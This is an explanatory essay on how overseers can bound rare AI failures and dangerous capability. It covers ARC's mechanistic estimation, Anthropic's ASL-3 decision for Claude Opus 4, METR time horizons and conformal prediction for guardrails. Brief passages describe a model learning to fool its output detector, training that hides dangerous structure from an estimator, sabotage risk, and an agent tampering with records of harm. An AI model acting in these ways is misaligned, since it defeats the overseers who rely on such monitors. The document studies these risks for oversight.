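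### Random networks and a contest

Most published results concern problems with no learned weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic formula has.

The best result so far for neural networks is in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026). MLPs are plain networks of fully connected layers, and the ones tested had random weights. Without running the network, the method describes the distribution of neuron values at each layer, working from the description of the layer before. Each description includes means and covariances, plus higher-order terms (*cumulants*) if the compute budget allows. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the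 method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, however, because the code was not optimised for the hardware.

The results on rare events matter more here. With about as much arithmetic as it takes to draw N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30 per cent, whereas sampling would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

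The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on low probabilities in which the Center's white-box methods also beat naive sampling. But *importance sampling*, which draws dangerous inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling, did better still. Naive sampling is therefore a weak baseline, and a developer who wants an estimate today would probably do better with a more sophisticated sampling method.

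A public contest offers similar evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) acknowledges that the center's methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites others to improve on them. It predicts that the best possible algorithms will not use sampling at all. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, which helps methods based on cumulants. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes in detail one cumulant-based entry, which was in about tenth place at the time.

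In the contest's first phase, one of the stronger mechanistic entries had 7.94 times the error of a sampler with carefully spaced inputs, though only about a quarter of the error of a version of the Center's own method. These figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary written with the help of a language model. Another contestant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, and it would still have placed only about fifth. The contest measured average outputs, though, and mechanistic methods have a bigger advantage on rare events.

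*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports the newest results, which concern a stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always strictly beats sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n is infinite. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always make this sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. The paper gives estimators that do so for several problems, including random logic formulas and, even in the worst case, chains of linear operations. But an internal OpenAI model disproved the general conjecture with a counterexample.

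The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which is only about matching sampling. It also matters little in practice, because a logarithmic speedup would be far too small to find one-in-a-billion failures. But it shows that any advantage over sampling has to come from the structure of particular networks, and nobody has yet demonstrated such an advantage on a trained language model.

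### Objections to the programme

The main gap is trained networks. The method for random networks starts from bell curves and tracks small departures from them, but training can make specific, complicated departures important. The Center proposes to supply an explanation that identifies which departures to track. Under the principle, a good explanation exists, but it is useful only if someone can find it. The Center therefore also has a version of the principle in which finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training the network.

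Even tiny trained networks have proved difficult to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, in a collection of small test cases, the largest network the group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A substantial effort to understand a network with 432 parameters failed. This is only indirect evidence against the programme, because its explanations are meant for an algorithm, not for people. Still, if researchers can't explain a 432-parameter network by hand, they will find it hard to check whether an algorithm has explained one with billions of parameters.

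The estimator also doesn't check the explanation it receives. The Center considers this acceptable if a trusted process writes the explanation during training. It says that adding a check might multiply the computing time by the number of parameters, which it doesn't expect to be feasible. An overseer would therefore have to trust the explanation and assume that it left out nothing important.

Training a network to lower its estimated failure rate could make any omission in the estimate worse, because training may favour networks whose dangerous structure the estimate leaves out. Training against a probe carries the same risk. Updating the explanation at every training step is meant to prevent this, but the updated explanation would have to capture the same structure that training tends to make harder to detect.

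The estimate also depends on a definition of catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* assumes a detector that labels each output and acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would then be close to zero, although the model could still be producing catastrophic outputs.

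## The release of Claude Opus 4: safeguards triggered by what could not be ruled out

A developer also has to decide how much protection a model needs before outsiders can use it. Here the hidden state is the model's capability, meaning what a determined person could achieve with its help. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out.

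### A case for every new model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger protection. The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Models well below this threshold get the company's baseline safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while models above it need ASL-3.

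Under the version of the policy that Anthropic (2024) adopted in October of that year, the company has to make a case that a new model is far enough below each threshold. The case has four parts:

1. *Threat models.* Anthropic describes the most likely and most serious ways someone could cause harm, and argues that it hasn't missed an important one.
2. *Evaluations.* Tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and testers check that a poor result isn't due to a badly designed test.
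3. *Elicitation.* Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker still can't get useful results. They test versions without safety training, because a refusal could hide an ability.
4. *Forecasting.* Staff estimate informally whether more training or better prompting would raise the results before the next full round of tests.

If Anthropic can't make this case, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then applies ASL-3 safeguards and checks that the model doesn't need ASL-4.

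Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous leading model, as sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold, although it had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic expected its next models to come near the threshold or cross it, so it started preparing ASL-3 protections before it knew whether those models would need them.

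Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of these stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tested it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 but was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3.

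### An interval with a soft upper end

Passing a test shows that a model can do at least that much, but failing one doesn't show that it can't, because it might have passed with a better prompt or further training. Similarly, a thousand harmless answers don't rule out a one-in-a-million failure. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, and an upper bound has to allow for abilities the testers failed to draw out.

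Suppose capability were measured on a scale where the threshold is 100. If a model scores 60 on tests and experts allow 25 for ability the tests may have missed, the interval is 60–85, and the company can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. With the same allowance, a better model that scores 80 has an interval of 80–105. Its best estimate might still be below 100, but the verdict is "undecided", which counts as an alarm under the policy. A satellite receiver likewise raises an alarm when its protection level exceeds the alert limit.

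No such scale exists, and Anthropic's allowance was a matter of expert judgement, without the years of error data behind a protection level.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, did include a numerical margin: a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions (Anthropic, 2026). It had used observations and rough forecasts instead. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, so they may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and the October 2024 version of the policy replaced the buffer with informal forecasts.

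The upper end of the interval is therefore not sound, and nobody has measured its coverage. The lower end is also somewhat uncertain, because the tests would overstate the danger if a model could answer questions about acquiring a virus very well but was of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known point estimate of capability. Its *50 per cent time horizon* measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and gives the length at which a model should succeed half the time. METR (2026) explains the calculation. Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

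p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours. If β is 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures imply, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours, 50 per cent on 12-hour tasks and 30 per cent on 48-hour tasks.

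METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

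A figure in hours looks far more precise than "could not rule out", but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 changes a lot with the analysis:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate, March 2026 | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
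| 95 per cent confidence interval | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the second row, the model is credited with successes it didn't have, yet its time horizon goes *down*. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50 per cent earlier. The last row is the most important for an overseer. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that row's interval are about 15 months of progress apart. METR's David Rein stressed to the newsletter Understanding AI that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

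The interval is so wide because few of the tests were hard enough for the model to fail. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the few long tasks are more often guessed than measured. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to warn that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR thus had a lower bound for Mythos Preview instead of a best estimate, which is the same one-sided evidence that Anthropic had about Opus 4.

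Longer tasks can raise this limit, but programs cannot check much of the work that matters in AI research. Newsroom America describes a test of such work from the November update, in which models had to design new evaluations for METR. The staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Human scoring is slow and leaves more room for disagreement about what a model can do.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at one doubling every four months. But equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains in ability. According to *On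 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for models than 2-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An estimate like this is more useful for planning when safeguards will be needed than for deciding whether a particular model needs them. It also couldn't have settled the question about Opus 4, because METR's tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, not biology.

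It bears more directly on another of Anthropic's thresholds, for models that automate AI research. Under the October 2024 policy, the company could rule out that a model had reached this threshold by showing that it couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This provided a measurable safety margin. Opus 4.6 had probably used up that margin by February 2026, since even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is within the two-to-eight-hour range.

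### Early protection and a permanent alarm

The rule let Anthropic apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The company says that this takes longer to determine the closer a model is to the threshold, so a rule that waited for proof of danger would have left Opus 4 on baseline safeguards in the meantime. Starting early also gave Anthropic time to test its new filters before the launch, by putting them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paying outsiders to find ways round them.

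These filters are language models that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. They inevitably block some legitimate requests, but Anthropic expected this to affect a small part of its traffic, and it lets vetted users apply for exemptions. It expected the extra computation to be moderate. Security took more effort. Anthropic lists more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, and in its 2024 policy it expected such security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees.

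The rule was practical mainly because an undecided result led to a release with stronger safeguards rather than a cancelled release. A pilot can't use a navigation service that becomes unavailable, but most users of Opus 4 would have noticed little difference. The rule would be much harder to follow if the required safeguards didn't exist yet.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It was always likely to lose that option for its most capable models, because each new model passes more of the tests, and a test that a model passes can't help show that it is below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. That seems sensible, but if the protections always apply, their use no longer distinguishes one model from the next.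 An overseer then has to look at whether the safeguards work and how close the model is to the next threshold.

### Who decides, and under what pressure

The chief executive and one other officer of Anthropic decide whether the case for a model is good enough, which is open to objection because the company earns money from releasing it. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic said it would seek comments from inside and outside the company, and send the decision and the evidence to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. More people would therefore see a weak case, but the two officers would still make the decision.

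In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research. In the same statement it conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On a strict reading of the 2024 rule, that difficulty is a reason to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic kept its determination but also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covers much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

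The company can also change what the safeguards require. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the launch, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to make this possible. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because a firm trigger protects less if the company can redefine the response as the trigger approaches.

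A third problem is competition. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

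Other developers have sometimes followed the principle Anthropic applied to Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system met the threshold for them.

### Thresholds in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, treats uncertainty differently depending on the risk. For chemical and biological weapons, it calls for a strong argument from developers that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For sabotage by an AI system, the threshold applies as soon as the system could *plausibly* carry it out, which is close to the old rule.

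The new wording of the AI research threshold shifts the burden of proof. The threshold now counts as met if Anthropic *determines* either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress is running, or will run, at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Plausibility is still enough for automation's role, but Anthropic no longer has to act just because it cannot rule out the doubling.

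This difference mattered in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's central estimate as about twice the earlier rate of progress, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In the policy's example of doubling, effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) grows ninefold in a year at the baseline rate and 81-fold at twice that rate. On the same baseline, METR's interval corresponds to yearly growth of about 17-fold to 729-fold.

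The best estimate is almost exactly on the threshold, and the interval extends well above and below it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already, while the company said in its stock-market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

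Under the rule that governed Opus 4, nobody would have had to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. An interval that included the threshold would have been enough reason to act as though it had. Under the current policy, much more depends on Anthropic's own finding, including whether it must give outside reviewers an almost unredacted copy of any risk report that it publishes with significant redactions.

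## Acting on a set or on a probability

When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it acted as though the model had. Whether an overseer should respond to uncertainty this way depends on how burdensome it is to act and how much harm an accident would do.

Suppose an overseer can stop a robot or let it continue. Stopping incurs a loss of 1, an accident incurs a loss of 30, and the estimated risk of an accident is 2 per cent. The expected loss from continuing is then 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so an overseer who wants the lowest expected loss lets the robot continue.

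A second overseer guards against every outcome in a set whose total probability must be at least 99 per cent. "No accident" has a probability of only 98 per cent, so the set must also contain "accident". The worst-case loss over the set is 30 if the robot continues and 1 if it stops, so this overseer stops it.

A third overseer doesn't trust the estimate and knows only that the risk is at most 10 per cent. The average loss from continuing could be as high as 3, so this overseer also stops the robot.

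| What the overseer acts on | Accident costs 30 | Accident costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A best estimate of 2% | Continue (0.6) | Stop (4) |
| Every outcome in a 99% set | Stop (30) | Stop (200) |
| Any risk up to 10% | Stop (3) | Stop (20) |

The figures in brackets are the losses from continuing, which each overseer compares with 1. Once "accident" is in the set, the second overseer ignores its probability and would stop the robot even if the loss from an accident were only slightly greater than the loss from stopping. The third weighs the loss from an accident against its probability, and would let the robot continue if the loss from an accident were less than 10.

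### Guaranteed utility and average utility

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) works out which kind of information suits which goal. Its utility u(a, y), the opposite of a loss, is the value of action a when the true state is y. The agent sees evidence x, such as an image, but not y.

An agent who wants the highest average utility should get calibrated probabilities. A forecast is *calibrated* if, among all cases with the same forecast, each state occurs as often as the forecast implies. If the robot continues in every situation with a forecast risk of 2 per cent, it will have an accident in 2 per cent of them, so the actual average loss from continuing is 0.6. The same reasoning applies to every forecast and action, so no rule that uses only the forecasts can achieve a higher average utility than choosing the action with the highest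 expected utility.

A risk-averse agent wants a guaranteed minimum instead. This agent chooses an action a(x) and a level v(x) that the utility should reach, subject to

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ v(X)] ≥ 1 − α

and tries to make v(x) as high as possible on average. In finance, this goal is known as maximising *value at risk*.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that this agent loses nothing by receiving only a prediction set C(x), provided that the designer has fitted the set to the agent's utilities. The agent then follows the *max-min rule*, which compares the actions by their worst utility over the states in the set and picks the best. The proof turns each kind of solution into the other:

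1. *From actions to sets.* Start with any actions a(x) that meet the guarantee at levels v(x). Let C(x) contain every state in which a(x) gives at least v(x). The true state is in C(x) exactly when the action reaches its level, so the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α. Within C(x), the action a(x) never gives less than v(x), so the max-min rule guarantees at least as much. (If C(x) is empty, the designer adds the state that allows the highest utility.)
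2. *From sets to actions.* Start with any sets that have coverage of at least 1 − α. Follow the max-min rule, and let v(x) be the chosen action's worst utility within the set. Whenever the set contains the true state, the utility is at least v(x), so the guarantee holds.

Although this result concerns what the agent needs to receive, the designer still needs probabilities to find the best sets. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), takes a model's estimated probabilities and uses held-out cases to set a single number that controls coverage. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities lower the guaranteed utility.

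### The price of a missed diagnosis

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays, with these utilities:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If a set contains all four conditions, the worst utilities of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the max-min choice is to order more tests.

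Maximising expected utility under calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but it assigned "no action" to more than 60 per cent of patients with COVID-19. With α at 2 per cent, RAC reduced that share to below 10 per cent and lowered average utility by less than 5 per cent.

Much of the problem lies in the table, so this is a weaker case for sets than it looks. For a patient who is either healthy or has COVID-19, "no action" has a higher expected utility than more tests whenever the patient is more than 57 per cent likely to be healthy. A doctor who would never send home someone with a 40 per cent chance of COVID-19 should give that mistake a much lower utility than 0. The probability rule chose the actions with the highest expected utility under the table, and Kiyani and colleagues then judged it by a standard that isn't in the table.

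### Outcomes outside the set

The max-min rule ignores everything outside the set. This is correct for an agent who cares only about a guaranteed level, but dangerous for one who cares about average losses. Suppose the robot's accident risk is 0.8 per cent and an accident means a loss of 200. "No accident" has a probability of 99.2 per cent, so a 99 per cent set can leave out "accident". The max-min rule then lets the robot continue, although the average loss from continuing is 1.6.

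Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this. They calculate the highest expected loss that an action could have if all the agent knows is that the set misses with probability at most α:

L_in + α·max(L_out − L_in, 0)

Here L_in is the action's worst loss inside the set and L_out is its worst loss outside. In the worst case, the true state is the worst one outside the set with probability α and the worst one inside it otherwise. For the robot, the worst-case expected loss from continuing is 0 + 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the overseer stops it. If an accident caused a loss of 30 instead of 200, the expected loss would be 0.3 and the overseer would let the robot continue.

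The correction doesn't prevent excessive caution. At a risk of 2 per cent, the set still contains "accident", so the overseer stops the robot even when the loss from an accident is only 30.

The formula also assumes that the miss rate is at most α in each situation, whereas conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge the discrepancy and rely on experiments to show that their method works anyway. On the X-rays with the original utilities, their method had slightly higher average losses than RAC but made fewer of the worst mistakes. When they multiplied the losses from the most serious mismatches by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while their method made almost none of the worst mistakes and had an average loss nearly as low as the probability rule's.

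With these higher losses, the probability rule also gives cautious decisions. In the comparison between healthy and COVID-19, it now selects "no action" over more tests only if the patient is more than 94 per cent likely to be healthy. An overseer who can state the losses honestly may therefore have less need for a set than the first X-ray results suggest.

### A guarantee for each action

RAC's guarantee averages over actions as well as situations. Suppose an overseer stops the robot in 80 per cent of situations, each time with a set that contains every outcome and so can't miss. With an overall miss rate of 1 per cent, the set can then miss in 5 per cent of the situations that matter, those where the robot continues.

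Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. This is harder to achieve because the sets determine which action the agent takes, so changing the sets also changes the groups of cases in which coverage has to hold. The earlier equivalence now holds in only one direction. Sets with the right coverage for each action still lead to safe decisions, but the best safe policy may be one that no such sets would produce.

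On the X-rays, with α at 5 per cent, the new method was the only one with valid coverage for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than RAC, though its guaranteed utility was slightly lower. It chose quarantine for 2.7 per cent of patients, whereas RAC and the other baselines never did.

The sets contained 3.37 of the four conditions on average, compared with 3.25 for RAC. Such a set is almost useless as a diagnosis. It can still justify an action, because choosing more tests guarantees a utility of at least 4 even when the set contains all four conditions. A set that is good for choosing an action may therefore describe the hidden state poorly.

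The sets for rare actions may also be larger than necessary. Zhu and colleagues prove that coverage for an action can exceed its target by at most the number of actions divided by the product of n + 1 and the action's frequency, where n is the number of calibration cases. With four actions, 1,000 cases and a frequency of 2.7 per cent, that limit is about 15 percentage points. Coverage can't exceed the 95 per cent target by more than 5 points anyway, so the theorem doesn't rule out sets far larger than necessary for this action.

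### The worst plausible theory

The third overseer, who knew only that the risk was at most 10 per cent, needs a basis for that limit. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive such a limit from a set of competing theories about the world. A *guardrail*, which blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, assigns each theory a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. It can then average the theories' predictions of harm, or use the worst prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

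To decide which theories are plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. For example:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of harm | Fraction of the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 1.00 |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.38 |
| C | 15% | 5% | 0.16 |
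| D | 5% | 40% | 0.05 |

The average risk is 3.85 per cent. The worst prediction is 40 per cent at k = 0.04, where all four theories count, but it falls to 5 per cent at k = 0.1 and 2 per cent at k = 0.2. If an accident is 30 times as bad as stopping the robot, the overseer should stop it at any risk above 3.3 per cent. The overseer would therefore stop the robot if it used the average, but not if it used the worst case at k = 0.2. A worst-case rule can be less cautious than an average because it gives no weight to the theories it drops.

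Bengio and colleagues prove that if k is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays on the plausible list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is on the list, the worst prediction is at least as high as the true risk. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, but not that the data be independent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The agent sees each reward with random noise and gradually infers the list. It prefers actions with high expected rewards, but a reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion that kills the agent and ends the game. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

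| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk (for comparison) | Almost none with a strict risk limit, many with a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | None with a strict limit, frequent with a looser one | Generally lower than with the true risk |
| Worst plausible theory, k near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Worst plausible theory, middling k | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
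| Worst plausible theory, k near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks anything | Higher at first, then lower as early deaths cut games short |

Even the guardrail that used the true risk allowed many deaths at a limit of 10 per cent, because the risk accumulates over a game. If every action carried a 10 per cent risk, the agent would die in 93 per cent of 25-step games.

The worst-case guardrail had no clear advantage over the average. For 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires k to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, because there are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. With k that close to zero, the guardrail blocks almost every action. At large values of k, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing harm.

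The worst-case rule is easier to justify when the data can't distinguish between two theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone *records* harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so no amount of data from that period favors either. If an agent considers tampering with the records, only the first theory predicts harm, and the average prediction depends on how probable each theory was at the start. With a small enough k, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the tampering before it happens. An overseer who sees only a language model's reports is in a similar position. The guardrail must still include the right theory and recognize tampering as harmful.

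### People who receive a set

All these rules assume an agent who follows them exactly. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial that tested what people do. Each of the 450 paid participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 got the model's three most likely answers, and 50 got a conformal set. Both kinds of set had about the same coverage, which participants knew.

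| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of conformal sets | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average size of conformal sets (fixed sets: 3) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy gain over fixed sets, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy gain over no help, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy of the model's best guess alone | 83% | 67% | 91% |

Conformal sets improved accuracy in all three tasks, and every gain in the table is statistically significant. The effect on speed was inconsistent, with a significant improvement only for names.

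The trial doesn't show why the sets helped. Conformal sets may have helped because they vary in size, so people can see when the model is unsure, or because they are smaller on average. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. In a follow-up on emotions, accuracy was 57 per cent with sets of 2.8 answers and 59 per cent with sets of 2.5. That difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with more conservative sets being less useful to people.

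The last row of the table is less encouraging. For emotions, people with conformal sets were right 59 per cent of the time, while the model's best guess was right 67 per cent of the time. The model alone also did better on names. So in two of the three tasks, an overseer would have been right more often by accepting the model's best guess without looking at the case. Cresswell and colleagues did not show anyone a best guess with a probability, so their trial is good evidence that variable sets help more than fixed ones, but not that sets help more than probabilities. They also tested ordinary people on everyday tasks, whereas an expert may know things that the model doesn't.

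### Several reasonable ways to use one set

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to predict how a set will affect decisions. Someone who wants the best average result and knows no more than the model has one correct way to use a calibrated probability, but no single correct way to use a set, because a set doesn't indicate which of its members are more likely.

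In one of their examples, a person starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for states A, B and C, and then receives the 95 per cent set {B, C}. Suppose C is a disease that is worth treating if its probability is above 40 per cent.

- Someone who keeps the relative odds of B and C and gives the set a total of 95 per cent arrives at 32 per cent for C, and doesn't treat.
- Someone who treats the members of the set as equally likely arrives at 50 per cent, and treats.
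- Someone who follows the max-min rule treats if missing the disease is worse than treating needlessly.
- Someone who knows how often each state occurs when the model returns {B, C} can calculate the right probability, which could be on either side of 40 per cent.

The first method wrongly uses average coverage as the probability that {B, C} contains the truth, but Hullman and colleagues consider it a plausible description of what people do. They also cite studies in which participants formed their own judgement first and used the set to check it, or looked at the set first and considered only the answers in it.

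The best design for a set depends on who will use it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users, an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set and a guesser who picks a member at random. Suppose one method returns three answers with 95 per cent coverage, and another returns a single answer that is right 80 per cent of the time. With the first method, the expert is right 95 per cent of the time and the guesser about 32 per cent. With the second, both are right 80 per cent of the time.

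Hullman and colleagues point out that a model's probability is calibrated only for the information the model has. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something important that isn't in the X-ray, and could make a worse decision by trusting the model's probability over that knowledge. Calibration also becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows, because the amount of data needed can increase exponentially. This difficulty is much smaller for a monitor that only has to distinguish "safe" from "unsafe", which is one reason to prefer a calibrated probability there when good calibration data exist.

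### Alarms that operators ignore

The stopping example assumed that an alarm always stops the robot. If operators are too overloaded to respond to every alarm, as at Milford Haven, a cautious rule can lose much of its value.

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 situations, of which 100 would end in an accident if nobody intervened. A rule based on a probability threshold catches 80 of those 100 and raises 120 false alarms, while a rule based on an envelope catches 99 and raises 1,900.

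| | Probability threshold | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 200 | 1,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 40% | 5% |
| Accidents if operators respond to every alarm | 20 | 1 |
| Accidents if operators respond to 80% of alarms | 36 | 21 |
| Accidents if operators respond to half of alarms | 60 | 51 |

If operators respond to the same share of alarms from each method, the envelope prevents more accidents. But only one in 20 envelope alarms is real, compared with two in five threshold alarms, so operators have much less reason to trust the envelope's. If they respond to every threshold alarm, the envelope is safer only if they respond to at least 81 per cent of its alarms. This assumes that operators ignore real and false alarms equally often. If they can tell some of them apart, the envelope does better.

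In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people adjusted their trust to the reliability they were told about. Participants with conformal sets chose an answer from the set 95, 92 and 99 per cent of the time in the three tasks, almost exactly the stated coverage. If operators adjusted their trust in alarms the same way, they would ignore most of those from the envelope. But the participants were choosing labels, not responding to alarms, and they saw the correct answer after every trial. An operator who stops a robot may never find out whether it would have had an accident, so even a correct alarm can look like a false one.
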